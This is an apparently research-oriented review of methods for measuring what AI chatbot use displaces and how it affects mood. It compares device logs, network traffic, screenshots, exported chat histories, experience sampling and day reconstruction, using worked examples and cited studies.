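# Measuring what AI chatbot use displaces, and how it affects mood, with app logs, experience sampling and day reconstruction

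## What displacement means and how time use and mood are measured

Displacement research is the study of what people give up when they take up a new technology. Researchers studied television this way in the 1950s, the home internet in the 1990s and social media later. They now study AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer requests in ordinary language. Time with a chatbot could replace television, sleep, a web search or a call to a friend. Because these losses are very different, researchers often also study mood, to learn whether people feel better or worse for the change.

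One way to measure what chatbot use displaces and how it affects mood is to combine device logs with people's repeated reports of their activities and feelings. Knierim, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Flow on Social Media?*, did this for social media, while Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants and surveyed people daily. No one appears to have combined logs of all phone use with a reconstruction of the whole day to study chatbot use. Researchers who want to do so have to combine methods developed for older media.

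### Twenty minutes and what they replace

Suppose a woman picks up her phone at 8:00 in the evening, spends 20 minutes asking a chatbot what to cook for her brother's visit, then calls a friend and talks for half an hour. What would she have done between 8:00 and 8:50 if the chatbot had been unavailable? Here are four possible answers.

| Without the chatbot | What the chatbot changed | Kind of change |
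|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes of television, then the call to her friend | 20 minutes less television | Time displacement |
| A 5-minute call to her mother for a recipe, 15 minutes with a novel, then the call to her friend | 5 minutes less with her mother, 15 minutes less reading | Functional displacement, with some time displacement |
| 50 minutes on recipe websites and no call to her friend | 50 minutes less searching, 30 minutes more with her friend | Time saved by faster work |
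| The television was on anyway: the same 20 minutes of it without a phone in her hand, then the call to her friend | No change in minutes | Overlap |

Time displacement means time spent on one activity that would otherwise have gone to another. Because the evening has a fixed length, the changes in other activities add up to minus 20 minutes in every row except the one for overlap. In that row, the person uses the chatbot while watching television, so counting both activities in full would make the evening 20 minutes too long.

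Functional displacement means that a chatbot takes over a purpose that another activity or person served, however little time is involved. The mother in the example loses five minutes of conversation, which a study that counted minutes would hardly detect, but she also stops being the person her daughter asks. According to Zhao and colleagues, an assistant can replace someone the user would have asked for help, or take over a task that would have brought the user into contact with other people. Most chatbot use is practical. In a classification they cite of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, practical guidance made up 28.8 per cent of use, information seeking 24.4 per cent and writing 23.9 per cent, while relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages. So if chatbots reduce human contact, they may do so mostly by answering questions about things like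 recipes and work, and less by providing companionship.

A new technology can also do an old job without crowding out anything else of value. Wallsten (2013), in *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online*, distinguishes internet uses of this kind, such as getting the news online, from new activities such as social media, which take time from other activities.

More chatbot time need not mean less social time. In the recipe example, 20 minutes with the chatbot replace 50 minutes of searching websites, leaving an extra half hour for the friend. If an assistant speeds up or automates work, people can spend the freed time socialising. Zhao and colleagues treat this efficiency account as the main rival to displacement. The two accounts predict opposite effects of the same 20 minutes on social time, and both could hold for the same person on different evenings.

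Older research gives some guidance on which activities chatbot use is likely to displace. *Where Does the Time Go?*, by Hall, Johnson and Ross, describes principles that researchers drew from the spread of television. According to the principle of functional similarity, a new medium mainly displaces activities that serve the same needs, as when cinema attendance fell in the 1950s and children with television read fewer comic books. A second principle, concerning "marginal fringe activities", is that people give up unstructured time more readily than time at work or school, and tend to take it from several activities at once. This makes the loss hard to measure. If 20 minutes come equally from five activities, each loses only four minutes, which few surveys could detect.

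### The evening that did not happen

In all four versions of the evening, a phone log would show a chatbot open from 8:00 to 8:20, then a call. Displacement is a claim about how that evening differs from the one the woman would have had without the chatbot, so even a complete record of what happened cannot establish it alone. Researchers need a substitute for the evening that did not happen, such as her other evenings, the evenings of people who do not use chatbots, or her evenings after someone has taken the chatbot away.

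None of these is a perfect substitute. She may turn to the chatbot on evenings when her friends are busy, and people who use chatbots heavily may differ from others in unrelated ways. Taking the service away at random deals with both problems, but it measures what people do when they give up an established habit. Hall and colleagues point out that this probably does not match what the habit displaced when they formed it. The woman might once have phoned her mother for recipes. After two years with a chatbot, she may have stopped calling, and if the service went down tonight she would search the web.

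In their own experiment, they randomly assigned daily social media users to carry on as usual or to abstain for one, two, three or four weeks. The 69 participants who switched between use and abstinence during the study reported 132 minutes of work on abstinent days, against 100 on days when they could use social media, and 33 minutes of web browsing against 27. Their time with close friends and family did not change. The time they recovered was not especially pleasant either, since across the whole sample, people who worked more on a given day reported lower well-being and a worse day. The study began with 211 participants and added 21 more, but the final sample was 135, partly because the researchers removed people who failed to abstain. This weakens the protection of random assignment, since people who manage to give up social media may differ from those who do not. Still, the result is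 a reason not to assume that screen time always displaces time with friends.

### The dispute over the internet

Researchers debated this assumption earlier, when the internet reached people's homes. In *Internet paradox*, Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998) followed 169 people in 73 households through their first one to two years online. Server software recorded hours online, email volume and websites visited, and the researchers linked these records to surveys of social involvement and well-being, an early approach similar to the combined method. People who used the internet more became less socially involved and lonelier, and their depressive symptoms increased. This was a paradox because they used the internet mainly to communicate.

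Most of these effects did not last. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, a chapter by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues adapted from the group's 2002 article *Internet Paradox Revisited*, reports a third survey of 208 members of the original families in February 1998. Greater internet use was no longer associated with loneliness and was now associated with declines in depressive symptoms, but it was still associated with increased stress. The group also followed 446 people in households that had recently bought a computer or a television. In this sample, heavier internet users gained slightly in face-to-face contact with friends and family, and watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as households came online. Extraverts tended to benefit, while introverts who used the internet more became lonelier.

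The internet may have changed between the samples, because many more of a user's friends were online by 1998, or the people may have changed. Kiesler and colleagues could not separate the two explanations in the original families. They had hoped to establish cause in the newer sample by giving free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers. But within six months 84 per cent of the control households had got access on their own, against 94 per cent of the households with the free service, and the experiment failed. Anyone who tries to create a comparison group for a popular chatbot faces the same difficulty.

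The political scientists Norman Nie and Sunshine Hillygus used time diaries to study internet use. Stanford GSB (2002) reported their finding that use at home was associated with much less time with friends and family, while use at work was not. The association was stronger for weekend use than for weekday use. Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008), in *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability*, added that use at work was associated with less time with colleagues. They explained these patterns with a "hydraulic" theory, in which time online replaces time with the people the user would otherwise have been with at that place and hour. The pattern fits the theory well, but a lack of company could also lead people to go online. Someone whose friends are away on Saturday might stay home and use the internet for that reason, and the diary would look the same.

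### Recording a day

*Passive logging* is the automatic recording of app, browser or account activity without asking the user. A log can show when each stretch of use starts and ends without relying on memory. De Vries, Baselmans and Bartels (2020) note in *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Well-Being*, a review of 53 smartphone studies, that phones can also collect location, movement, light and noise. But an app log does not show why the user opened the chatbot, who was in the room or how the user felt. It also misses most of what the user might have done instead. Hall and colleagues considered tracking programs for future work but observed that these could not measure the 18 other activities in their survey.

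*Experience sampling* uses short surveys during daily life to ask people what they are doing and how they feel at that moment. It grew out of research on flow, a state of deep, effortless absorption in a task that is most likely when the challenge matches the person's skill, the goals are clear and the feedback is unambiguous. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi first studied flow by asking people in interviews to recall their peak experiences. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, he devised experience sampling when pagers became popular. Participants filled in a form each time their pager went off, which happened at random times. *Optimal experience in work and leisure* (Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre, 1989) followed 78 workers this way for a week and found that the great majority of flow experiences occurred at work rather than in leisure.

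*Validity and Reliability of the Experience-Sampling Method* (Csikszentmihalyi and Larson, 1987) includes a form that asks for the main thing the person was doing and, separately, anything else they were doing, so it could record chatbot use in front of the television. It also asks for mood on scales such as happy to sad and lonely to sociable. If a prompt to fill in the form arrives at a random moment in each two-hour block, a 20-minute session inside a block has a one in six chance of coinciding with it. Over many days the prompts give a fair picture of how often someone uses a chatbot, but they will usually miss any particular session and what came before and after it.

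*Day reconstruction* fills those gaps from memory. Participants divide a recent period into episodes and report the time, activity, company and feelings of each. Kahneman and colleagues (2004), in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, designed it to combine the completeness of a time budget with the detail of experience sampling, using procedures meant to reduce recall errors. They tested it on 909 employed women, who reconstructed the preceding day, and the reports corresponded closely to established results from experience sampling. The method provides the order and duration of episodes, which displacement research needs. However, it records feelings as people remember them, not as they occur, and participants may leave out a short chatbot session within a longer episode, as our cook might well do by writing only "planned dinner, 8:00 to 8:20".

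The *daily diary* requires much less of participants, who complete one short survey a day with totals or an overall rating of that day. Participants in Hall and colleagues' experiment did this for up to 28 days. They split 16 waking hours into four blocks, divided the 240 minutes of each block among 19 categories, and answered eight questions about their mood and the quality of the day. People can keep this up for weeks, but a single mood rating cannot show whether someone felt low before or after using the chatbot. Each block also had to total exactly 240 minutes, so someone who chatted in front of the television had to take minutes from one activity to credit the other, which made overlap look like displacement. The diary left out eight hours of the night, so it could not detect lost sleep.

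### Mood, loneliness and life satisfaction

Momentary mood and life satisfaction can change independently. Momentary mood is how happy, sad or calm someone feels at a given time, and it varies over the day with place and activity. Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life as a whole. De Vries and colleagues note that scores on general well-being questionnaires stay fairly stable, and that two people with the same score can have very different weeks, one steady and the other full of ups and downs. Their review also found higher well-being in the evenings and at weekends, a pattern that disappeared once researchers accounted for location and activity. If people mostly chat with a bot on Saturday evenings, a study may therefore wrongly attribute their usual Saturday mood to the bot.

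Loneliness is different again, because it concerns the contact people feel they lack. In *Why Researchers Should Think "Real-World"*, Reis (2011) uses the example of isolation among older adults. Some may see people often but find the contact unfulfilling, while others see few people and feel connected enough. Time spent in company and reported loneliness therefore can't substitute for each other, and Reis recommends collecting both. He makes a similar case for collecting both momentary reports, which capture experience as it happens, and retrospective reports, which capture how people understand it afterwards.

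A study can find an effect on one outcome and none on the others. In Hall and colleagues' diaries, people who were free to use social media rated their day worse when they used it more, but their use was not associated with their affective well-being, measured by items such as feeling calm or happy. When Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away, loneliness fell, but emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

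## How chatbot use is logged and turned into minutes

A device log contains events, such as an app opening or a message being sent, and researchers have to calculate the minutes of use from them. The same evening can come out as 2 minutes of chatbot use or 31, depending on where researchers record the events and how they combine them.

They can record chatbot use in six places, each with its own blind spots.

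| Where researchers record | What they capture | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| App in the foreground | When the app comes onto the screen and leaves it, including time spent reading | Chatbots in a browser or inside another app; whether anyone was looking |
| Keyboard | Time spent typing in each app | Reading, waiting and speech |
| Network traffic | When a device contacts a chatbot's servers, and how much data passes | What the user was doing, and whether anyone was there |
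| Browser history or extension | The address of each page and when it loaded | Apps and other devices; when the user stopped reading |
| Screenshots | What was on the screen every few seconds, including assistants inside other apps | Speech with the screen off; other devices |
| The chatbot account's own history | Messages and their times, from every device signed in to the account | Other chatbots, signed-out use, deleted conversations and reading time |

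The foreground record, which covers the app on the screen, suits displacement research best because it gives the start and end of each use. Phones already keep this record for their owners, but researchers' access to it depends on the phone.

### What Android and the iPhone allow

According to Android Developers' *UsageStatsManager*, the official reference for this function, a research app can read an Android phone's record of app use if the participant grants access in the settings. The research app can then obtain a list of events with their exact times, but the phone keeps these for only a few days, so the app has to copy them regularly. It can also obtain totals for each app by day, week, month or year. These go back further but are much less useful for reconstructing an evening, because the system may widen a request to the nearest whole interval. A researcher who asks for 8:00 to 9:00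 may get the whole day. Another query gives the duration of app use over the past 30 days, grouped in a similar way. Researchers using Android logs therefore have to start recording before the days they want to examine.

The iPhone is much more restrictive. In a developer forum thread, *How can I access app usage data from other apps in iOS?*, an Apple engineer explained that an app generally cannot monitor other apps. The main exception is the set of tools behind Apple's Screen Time feature, which let an app show people a report of their own activity but not extract the figures. An Apple engineer confirmed in another thread, *Is Screen Time trapped inside DeviceActivityReport on purpose?*, that this restriction is deliberate. According to the documentation for *Device Activity*, one of these tools, an app can receive an alert when someone's use of another app reaches a set threshold. A series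 of alerts could in principle give rough totals, but developers on Apple's *Device Activity* forum report that some alerts arrive immediately and others never arrive.

The same developers describe a new function, available since iOS 26.4, that gives an app the names of other apps and the time spent in each. Members of the public can use it only if their phone is in the European Union and their Apple account belongs to an EU country. Even there, it is unclear whether a research team could receive the data, because Apple's licence bars developers from sharing usage data beyond the individual and their device. A developer who asked Apple whether this applies to the new function got no clear answer. Another drawback, reported by a developer on Apple's *Family Controls* forum, is that only one app or service can have the data at a time, so the phone's own Screen Time page stops showing new use.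 For most iPhone studies, researchers will have to record app use elsewhere.

### Eleven seconds a day

Another way to log chatbot use is through the keyboard. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) used data from Aura, a parental monitoring app whose own keyboard records when a child is typing and in which app. They added network data for ChatGPT, the only chatbot they could identify accurately that way. Their sample was 6,488 US children aged 4 to 17, and the app recorded them for an average of 141 days between September 2024 and April 2025.

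Of these children, 2,072, or 31.9 per cent, used a generative AI app at least once. The share rose from 5.6 per cent at ages 4 to 7 to 50.4 per cent at ages 15 to 17. ChatGPT was the most common app, used by 78.8 per cent of these users, but 7 of the 17 apps with ten or more users were companionship apps. Users spent a mean of 2.37 minutes a day on generative AI apps and a median of 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day. Across the sample, generative AI made up 0.40 per cent of all smartphone use, and the children spent 1.5 minutes on AI apps for every 100 minutes on social apps.

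Typing time excludes occasions when a child opens the app and does nothing, which Maheux and colleagues count as a strength. But it also excludes most of what people do with a chatbot's answer. A boy who types a homework question in 15 seconds and studies the reply for five minutes is logged for 15 seconds. If he asks the question aloud, the keyboard records nothing. Any use in a web browser is missing too, and homework may be more common there. The researchers consider their estimates conservative. Their count of users is probably not far off, since 51 per cent of 13-to-18-year-olds in a national survey reported using chatbots. The minutes are likely to be much less accurate, because a child who reads for an hour and types for one minute is counted as a user but logged for only one minute.

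Chatbot use was concentrated among a minority of users, which matters for displacement even if the true figures are several times higher. Three-quarters of users averaged 0.84 minutes a day or less, so the top quarter accounted for almost nine-tenths of the group's average. If every minute with a chatbot replaced a minute of something else, the median user would lose 11 seconds of other activities a day, which no survey could detect. A study of typical users could therefore find no displacement even if the heaviest users were losing hours. Researchers need to recruit enough heavy users to study them separately.

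Daily averages also hide busy days. A child at the median, observed for 141 days, would have typed for about 25 minutes in all. If that happened on one evening, perhaps before a test, the chatbot could have displaced a noticeable amount of another activity. Averages across users can also hide lost sleep. Users averaged 0.56 minutes between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., but the heaviest night-time user averaged 84. To find such losses, researchers have to compare individual days and nights.

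### Traffic, screenshots and exported histories

Network records cover both apps and browsers. Hu, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens*, asked engineering students to route their internet traffic through a research server for three weeks, using a virtual private network (VPN). The server logged the site, time and amount of data for each connection, but not the content. It recorded 27.2 million connections from 203 devices, with 4.9 per cent of the connections going to AI services.

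Most of the students' AI sessions lasted less than ten minutes, yet average use rose from about one hour a day to more than seven in the last week of the semester. Seven hours would take 42 ten-minute sessions, so a few very long sessions probably raised the average. Some students may have worked with a chatbot all day before an exam, but a page left open can also keep contacting the server after the student has left, and the two look the same in a traffic log.

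Researchers can often tell them apart from screenshots. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) captured the screens of 17 Android users every five seconds for a week and had an AI model classify what people were doing on social media. They also asked participants what they intended to do, and found that people who opened a social media app to communicate did something else there over 60 per cent of the time. For the 20 minutes that the cook spent planning her brother's dinner, the method would yield 240 images, enough to distinguish typing, reading and a screen that never changes. It would also capture her brother's messages and anything else she opened, which makes it the most intrusive of the six methods.

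Only the chatbot account's history is designed to include the conversation itself. Researchers obtain it through *data donation*, in which participants export their records from a service and hand them over. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT and Claude histories from 82 US adults, who averaged 591 conversations and 3,555 messages in 2025. That is about ten messages a day, but the number of minutes depends on how long people spent writing and reading them. Participants could delete any part of their history before the analysis, so a day with no messages may mean that someone didn't use a chatbot or that they removed that day's messages to keep them private. Fang and colleagues describe exporting data from the providers as ranging "from cumbersome to impossible".

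### Opening a page, loading a conversation, sending a message

The addresses that a browser requests can distinguish several kinds of chatbot use, although browser records look cruder than an account history. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied US desktop computers in a panel run by Comscore, a measurement company, from October 2024 to July 2025. The data contain no questions or answers, but ChatGPT's website makes different requests when someone opens a page, loads a conversation or sends a message.

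| Action | What the browser requests | Households, out of 45,386 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a page | The home page or a conversation's page | 9,481 in ten months |
| Loading a conversation while signed in | An address containing the conversation's identifier | 5,265 in ten months |
| Sending a message while signed in | A separate address that receives the message | 2,361 in July 2025, including requests that prepare a message |

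Counting page visits as use would classify 80 per cent more households as ChatGPT users than counting signed-in conversations would. Some of the extra households may have looked at the page and left. Others used ChatGPT without an account. In July 2025, 26 per cent of the households that visited the site made requests to send messages this way. An exported account history would not include those messages.

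Sent messages are the clearest evidence of use, but Comscore's records cover them well only in July 2025, because the site was moving to a new address for messages. OpenAI does not document that address and could change it without notice, which could look like a sudden change in people's habits. Shi and colleagues therefore based their main measure on loaded conversations, although this also counts old conversations that people open only to reread.

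### From events to minutes

A foreground log records when the app appeared on screen and when it went away, so researchers can subtract one time from the other. Messages and page loads are single moments, so researchers group them into *sessions*, which are runs of events close enough together to treat as one stretch of use. When the gap between two events exceeds a chosen limit, the second event starts a new session. In the simplest version, a session lasts from its first event to its last.

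Suppose that on another evening the cook sends messages at 20:00, 20:02, 20:09 and 20:31. The gaps are 2, 7 and 22 minutes.

| A new session starts after a gap of more than | Sessions | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20:00 to 20:02; 20:09; 20:31 | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 20:00 to 20:09; 20:31 | 9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 20:00 to 20:31 | 31 minutes |

With the shortest limit, two of her four messages each become a separate session of zero length. The longest limit counts the 22 minutes before her last message as chatbot use, even if she spent most of that time chopping onions.

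Now suppose she read the reply to her third message until 20:13, put the phone down, and read the reply to her fourth until 20:35. She used the chatbot for 13 minutes and then for 4, but none of the three limits gives the total of 17. The 10-minute limit correctly finds two sessions but misses the four minutes of reading at the end of each. A researcher could add a fixed allowance after each session's last message, and four minutes would be exactly right here. But message times alone can't show how long the allowance should be, because one person may glance at the answer while another cooks from it.

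Idle screens cause the opposite error. If she leaves the recipe open on a laptop while she cooks, a foreground log counts the whole time, even if she looks at it only twice. Sometimes a page adds time without being visible. A developer reports on Apple's forum that Instagram, open in a background tab on a Mac, used up the time limit on the owner's iPhone. The maker of one sec, an app that helps people cut down on social media, reports Screen Time totals of up to 20 hours a day for a single website. Message times will usually give too few minutes and foreground times too many, so researchers who have both can at least measure the gap.

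Researchers often check whether changing the time limit that separates sessions affects their results. Hu and colleagues ended a session after five minutes without activity and found consistent patterns with three and ten. Shi and colleagues set the limit at one hour between loads of the same conversation. That falls between the median gap when a household loaded one conversation twice in a row (13 seconds) and the median when it loaded a different conversation in between (82 minutes). The one-hour limit gave 409,133 sessions, while half an hour gave 4.9 per cent more and two hours gave 4.4 per cent fewer.

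That is reassuring for a study of how often people use a chatbot, like Shi and colleagues', but less helpful for a study of minutes, because a few long gaps can add a lot of time while barely changing the number of sessions. A long limit can also count the activity that the chatbot is supposed to displace as chatbot use. In the Comscore data, 79 per cent of ChatGPT sessions had a visit to or from Google, Bing or Yahoo within half an hour before or after. If the cook spent her 22-minute gap on recipe websites, the 30-minute limit would count that time as chatbot use. Displacement studies should therefore report minutes under several limits and, ideally, check what else people did during the gaps.

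### Assistants inside other apps

All these methods depend on researchers being able to recognise chatbot use, which is difficult when an assistant is part of a search engine. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* reports that, of 900 US adults whose browsing was studied in March 2025, 58 per cent made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Only 13 per cent visited the website of a chatbot or another generative AI tool. How common AI use was in this group therefore depends on whether seeing a summary counts.

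Hu and colleagues at first treated traffic to Google as use of Gemini, Google's AI model, because Google had built Gemini's summaries into its search results. On one device, they counted 80,531 Gemini requests against 15,371 for ChatGPT. They then left Gemini out of the usage totals, which removed the inflated count but also any real conversations with Gemini. A request to Google does not show whether a summary appeared or whether the user read it. For displacement research, it seems best to count summaries separately, because someone who reads one is still searching the web.

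Assistants inside messaging apps could cause a worse error. A foreground log records a conversation with one as time in the messaging app, and a researcher who treats messaging as social contact will count it as time with friends, even if it replaced time with friends. Phones can also log one app as another from the same company. A developer on Apple's forum reports that Screen Time records use of Meta's Muse app, launched in September 2026, as use of Facebook. Screenshots would usually settle such cases, and participants can also say which assistants they use and where.

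### Speech, second devices and agents

When someone talks to a chatbot through earphones on a walk, the phone may be in a pocket with the screen off, so foreground-app logs, keyboard logs and screenshots will all miss the conversation. Network traffic may show a connection, but not whether the person was speaking or had forgotten to end the call. The account history can help if the service saves a transcript. Because the conversation took place during the walk, it may not have displaced any other activity, even if its length is known.

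When someone uses several devices, their total minutes can come out too low or too high. Comscore's desktop records miss phones, and Pew's cover only the devices that people registered. Hu and colleagues let students register a phone and a laptop, but to protect privacy they kept no record of who owned each device, so they could not add up one person's use. Even with that record, researchers have to merge overlapping times before adding them up. If the cook has a chatbot open on her phone from 8:00 to 8:10 and on her laptop from 8:05 to 8:20, the two times add up to 25 minutes, but only 20 minutes of her evening have passed.

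Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without further instructions, can keep working while the user does something else, so their running time can't be counted as the user's. Suppose the cook asks an agent at 8:00 to plan a weekend away, watches a film while it works, and reads the result at 8:45. She spends one minute typing and three reading, so the chatbot gets only four minutes of her attention. A traffic log might show 45 minutes of activity, and a session rule that joins her request to the reply might give a similar figure. Researchers should record the agent's running time separately, because it may still matter; without the agent, she might have spent the evening comparing hotels. If the agent works in her own browser, it can also fill the history with pages she never saw, and researchers might then mistake the time she spent watching the film for time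 spent searching the web.

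## How momentary prompts and day reconstruction record activities and mood

If the cook watches a film while an agent plans her weekend, a log can show that the agent ran for 45 minutes. Researchers have to ask her what she was doing during that time, who was with her and whether she enjoyed it. They can ask during the evening (experience sampling) or the next day (day reconstruction).

### When the prompts arrive

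*Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis* (Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 recent experience-sampling studies in psychology and psychiatry and counted how many used each method of timing surveys. Some studies combined several methods, and about a tenth did not report which they used.

| Timing | When participants answer | Share of studies | Drawback for chatbot research |
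|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-random | At a random moment within each block of the day | 46.9% | Misses most short sessions |
| Fixed | At the same times every day | 29.6% | Can always catch, or always miss, a habit tied to the clock |
| Random | At any moment of the day | 14.8% | Prompts can bunch together and leave hours uncovered |
| Event-triggered | After a certain kind of event, such as a conversation | 11.1% | Gives no information about the rest of the day |

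*Having versus not having social interactions in patients diagnosed with depression* used fixed timing, with six prompts a day at three-hour intervals, for example from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. That schedule would miss every session if the cook asked a chatbot for a recipe at 6:30 each evening. If she asked at 8:00, it would catch every session, and researchers would greatly overestimate her use. Random timing within blocks avoids both errors.

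Event-triggered surveys seem better suited to brief activities, but participants usually have to notice the event and start the survey themselves. In *Routineness of Social Interactions Is Associated With Higher Affective Well-Being*, older adults spent 21 days reporting their text-based conversations and any spoken ones longer than five minutes. The researchers asked them to report each conversation as soon as possible, but the average report came almost three hours later. A research app could avoid this delay by opening a survey whenever a chatbot closes. But surveys that appear only after chatbot use would soon reveal what the study is about, and would provide no other moments for comparison unless researchers added random prompts.

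In Peeters and colleagues' review, the median study sent five prompts a day for ten days and gave participants 30 minutes to answer each one. The median response rate was 76.7 per cent. These figures cover studies that used surveys alone, because the reviewers excluded any that also analysed phone sensor data.

### What the surveys ask

*Quality over quantity*, a study of autistic traits and social contact in young people, sent participants ten prompts a day between 7:30 a.m. and 10:30 p.m. for six days and gave them 15 minutes to answer each one. Each survey had up to 57 questions, including who participants were with and how they felt just before the prompt. They could choose several kinds of company, which the researchers grouped as alone, with familiar people such as relatives and friends, or with less familiar people such as colleagues and strangers.

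A chatbot study could manage with far fewer questions:

| Topic | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Main activity | What were you doing just before the prompt? | In the participant's own words |
| Second activity | Were you doing anything else at the same time? | In the participant's own words |
| Company | Who was with you? | Nobody, partner, relative, friend, colleague, someone else; choose all that apply |
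| Contact at a distance | Were you talking or writing to anyone who was not there? | The same list |
| Mood | How happy, relaxed, anxious, sad and lonely did you feel? | A scale for each feeling |

The words "just before the prompt" matter because people don't answer at once. Miller (2020) instead asked, "Immediately before you started this survey, what were you doing?" in *Experience Sampling and Day Evaluations*, a dissertation on how students remember their days. Suppose a prompt arrives at 8:05, while the cook is using a chatbot, and she answers at 8:25, during a pause in the call to her friend. She would report the call with Miller's wording, but the chatbot with the wording in the table, provided she remembered what she was doing 20 minutes earlier. The chatbot answer is more useful for measuring how people spend their time, because the researchers chose 8:05 at random, while she chose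 when to respond.

### The odds of catching ten minutes

Suppose the cook is awake for 16 hours, or 960 minutes, and uses a chatbot once a day for ten minutes. Researchers divide her day into six blocks of 160 minutes and send a prompt at a random moment in each. If the session falls within one block, the chance that a prompt arrives during it is

10 ÷ 160 = 1/16, or about 6 per cent.

Six prompts scattered over the whole day without blocks would give almost the same chance. If she answers 76.7 per cent of prompts, the researchers will catch about one session in 21. Even if she answers every prompt for ten days, they have a 52 per cent chance, or (15/16)¹⁰, of missing all ten sessions.

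Adding more prompts helps only a little. The busiest schedule in Peeters and colleagues' review had 21 prompts a day, which would still miss almost four in five of her sessions. Many people also use chatbots for much less than ten minutes. The median young user in Maheux and colleagues' study typed for 11 seconds a day, so six daily prompts would catch that typing about once in two and a half years.

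Random prompts can still measure average use across a group. If 100 people like the cook each receive 60 prompts over ten days, about 62 of the 6,000 prompts will arrive during a chatbot session. That is about 1 per cent, which correctly translates to about ten minutes of a 16-hour day. But 62 reports from 100 people are fewer than one each, too few to compare how any one person felt with and without a chatbot. Researchers need that comparison to study the chatbot's effect on mood.

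### Waiting until someone picks up the phone

Researchers can get more answers by sending the survey when the participant is already using the phone. A team in Germany tested this with 395 Android users over four weeks in 2023, while an app logged their phone use. Each participant spent one week on each of four survey schedules, in random order. Surveys were due either at fixed times or at random times within three-hour blocks, and appeared either when due or the next time the participant used the phone.

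Participants answered 32 to 33 per cent of the surveys that appeared when due, and 54 to 55 per cent of those that appeared when they next used their phones, which was about half an hour later. The researchers found no difference between the two methods in average reported mood, in how long people took to answer, or in how often they contradicted themselves or gave the same answer to every question. Fixed and random times produced similar response rates except in the early morning, probably because the fixed schedule began at 7 a.m., when many participants may have been asleep.

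The phone logs showed that, around the time of a survey, participants used their phones for about a minute more when the survey times were random than when they were fixed. They may have been checking for surveys, which would be a problem for anyone measuring phone use. But this difference also disappeared when the researchers left out the early mornings, so it could have had the same cause.

For chatbot research, the higher response rate may not be worth having. If the cook picks up her phone to ask about a recipe and a survey appears at that moment, she will report what she was doing before she opened the chatbot. Over many days, the reports would describe the moments before phone use and miss the use itself. Surveys that appear at their scheduled times have a milder form of this problem, because people are probably more likely to notice them when they are already holding the phone. Researchers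 can use the logs to check how often this happens.

### Reconstructing yesterday

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)*, published the complete questionnaire for day reconstruction, which participants fill in as follows:

1. They write down when they woke up and went to sleep the day before.
2. They divide the day into episodes, like the scenes of a film, and give each one a name, a start time and an end time. A new episode might begin when they went somewhere else, changed activity or met different people. The form has room for ten episodes each in the morning, afternoon and evening.
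3. They add private notes about what happened and how they felt. They keep this diary, so they can include details that they would not tell a researcher.
4. They open a second envelope and, for every episode, report the times, what they were doing, where they were and whom they were interacting with, including by phone.
5. They rate 12 feelings in each episode, such as happy, worried and tired, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much).

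Participants open the second envelope only after they complete the diary, because knowing the later questions might change how they remember the day or lead them to leave out episodes. Adults usually need 45 to 75 minutes for the full set of materials, which also includes questions about their lives and jobs.

The cook might recall that while making dinner that evening, she spent ten minutes asking a chatbot how to rescue a sauce.

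| Episode | Time | Activities ticked | Interacting with | Happy (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made dinner | 6:30 to 7:50 | Preparing food; computer/internet/email | No one | 4 |
| Phoned a friend | 7:50 to 8:20 | On the phone | Friend | 6 |
| Watched a film | 8:20 to 9:50 | Watching TV; relaxing | No one | 3 |

Because each episode has a length, researchers can weight her feelings by time. Her average happiness is (80 × 4 + 30 × 6 + 90 × 3) ÷ 200 = 3.85. A simple average of the three ratings is higher, at 4.33, because it gives the half-hour call as much weight as the film.

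The chatbot use barely shows in this record, however. Participants can tick several activities for one episode, but the form does not record how long each lasted, so her ten minutes with the chatbot would look the same as two or eighty. Her rating of 4 describes the whole episode, including any worry about the sauce. Kahneman and colleagues tell participants that episodes usually last between 15 minutes and two hours, so they are even less likely to list a ten-minute session separately.

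Cobb and Gross, in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, found signs of this merging in a small study. They randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of dividing a day into episodes. One group listed episodes whenever a phone prompted them, roughly every 90 minutes. Another wrote down each episode as it ended, and the third reconstructed all the day's episodes the next day.

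| Group | Participants | Mean episode | Shortest episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted during the day | 6 | 80 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Noted each episode as it ended | 5 | 97 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reconstructed the next day | 6 | 110 minutes | 30 minutes |

The difference between the prompted and reconstructed episodes was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the reported p-value matches a test that treats all 157 episodes as independent. The episodes came from only 17 people, who may simply have had different days, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Still, the difference is in the direction expected if people merge short episodes when they look back. None of the six people who reconstructed their day reported an episode as short as a typical chatbot session.

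### What people forget by the evening

Miller measured memory more directly by asking students about the same activities twice. The students received ten prompts between 9:15 a.m. and 7:30 p.m., and that evening they recalled what they had done in each hour of the day. Judges then compared the two reports for 2,284 activities by 310 students.

| Result of the comparison | Share of activities |
|---|---|
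| The reports matched | 53% |
| They differed only in wording | 3% |
| One was more specific than the other | 18% |
| The student recalled the activity at the wrong time | 13% |
| The student recalled something that appeared not to have happened | 10% |
| Other errors | 2% |

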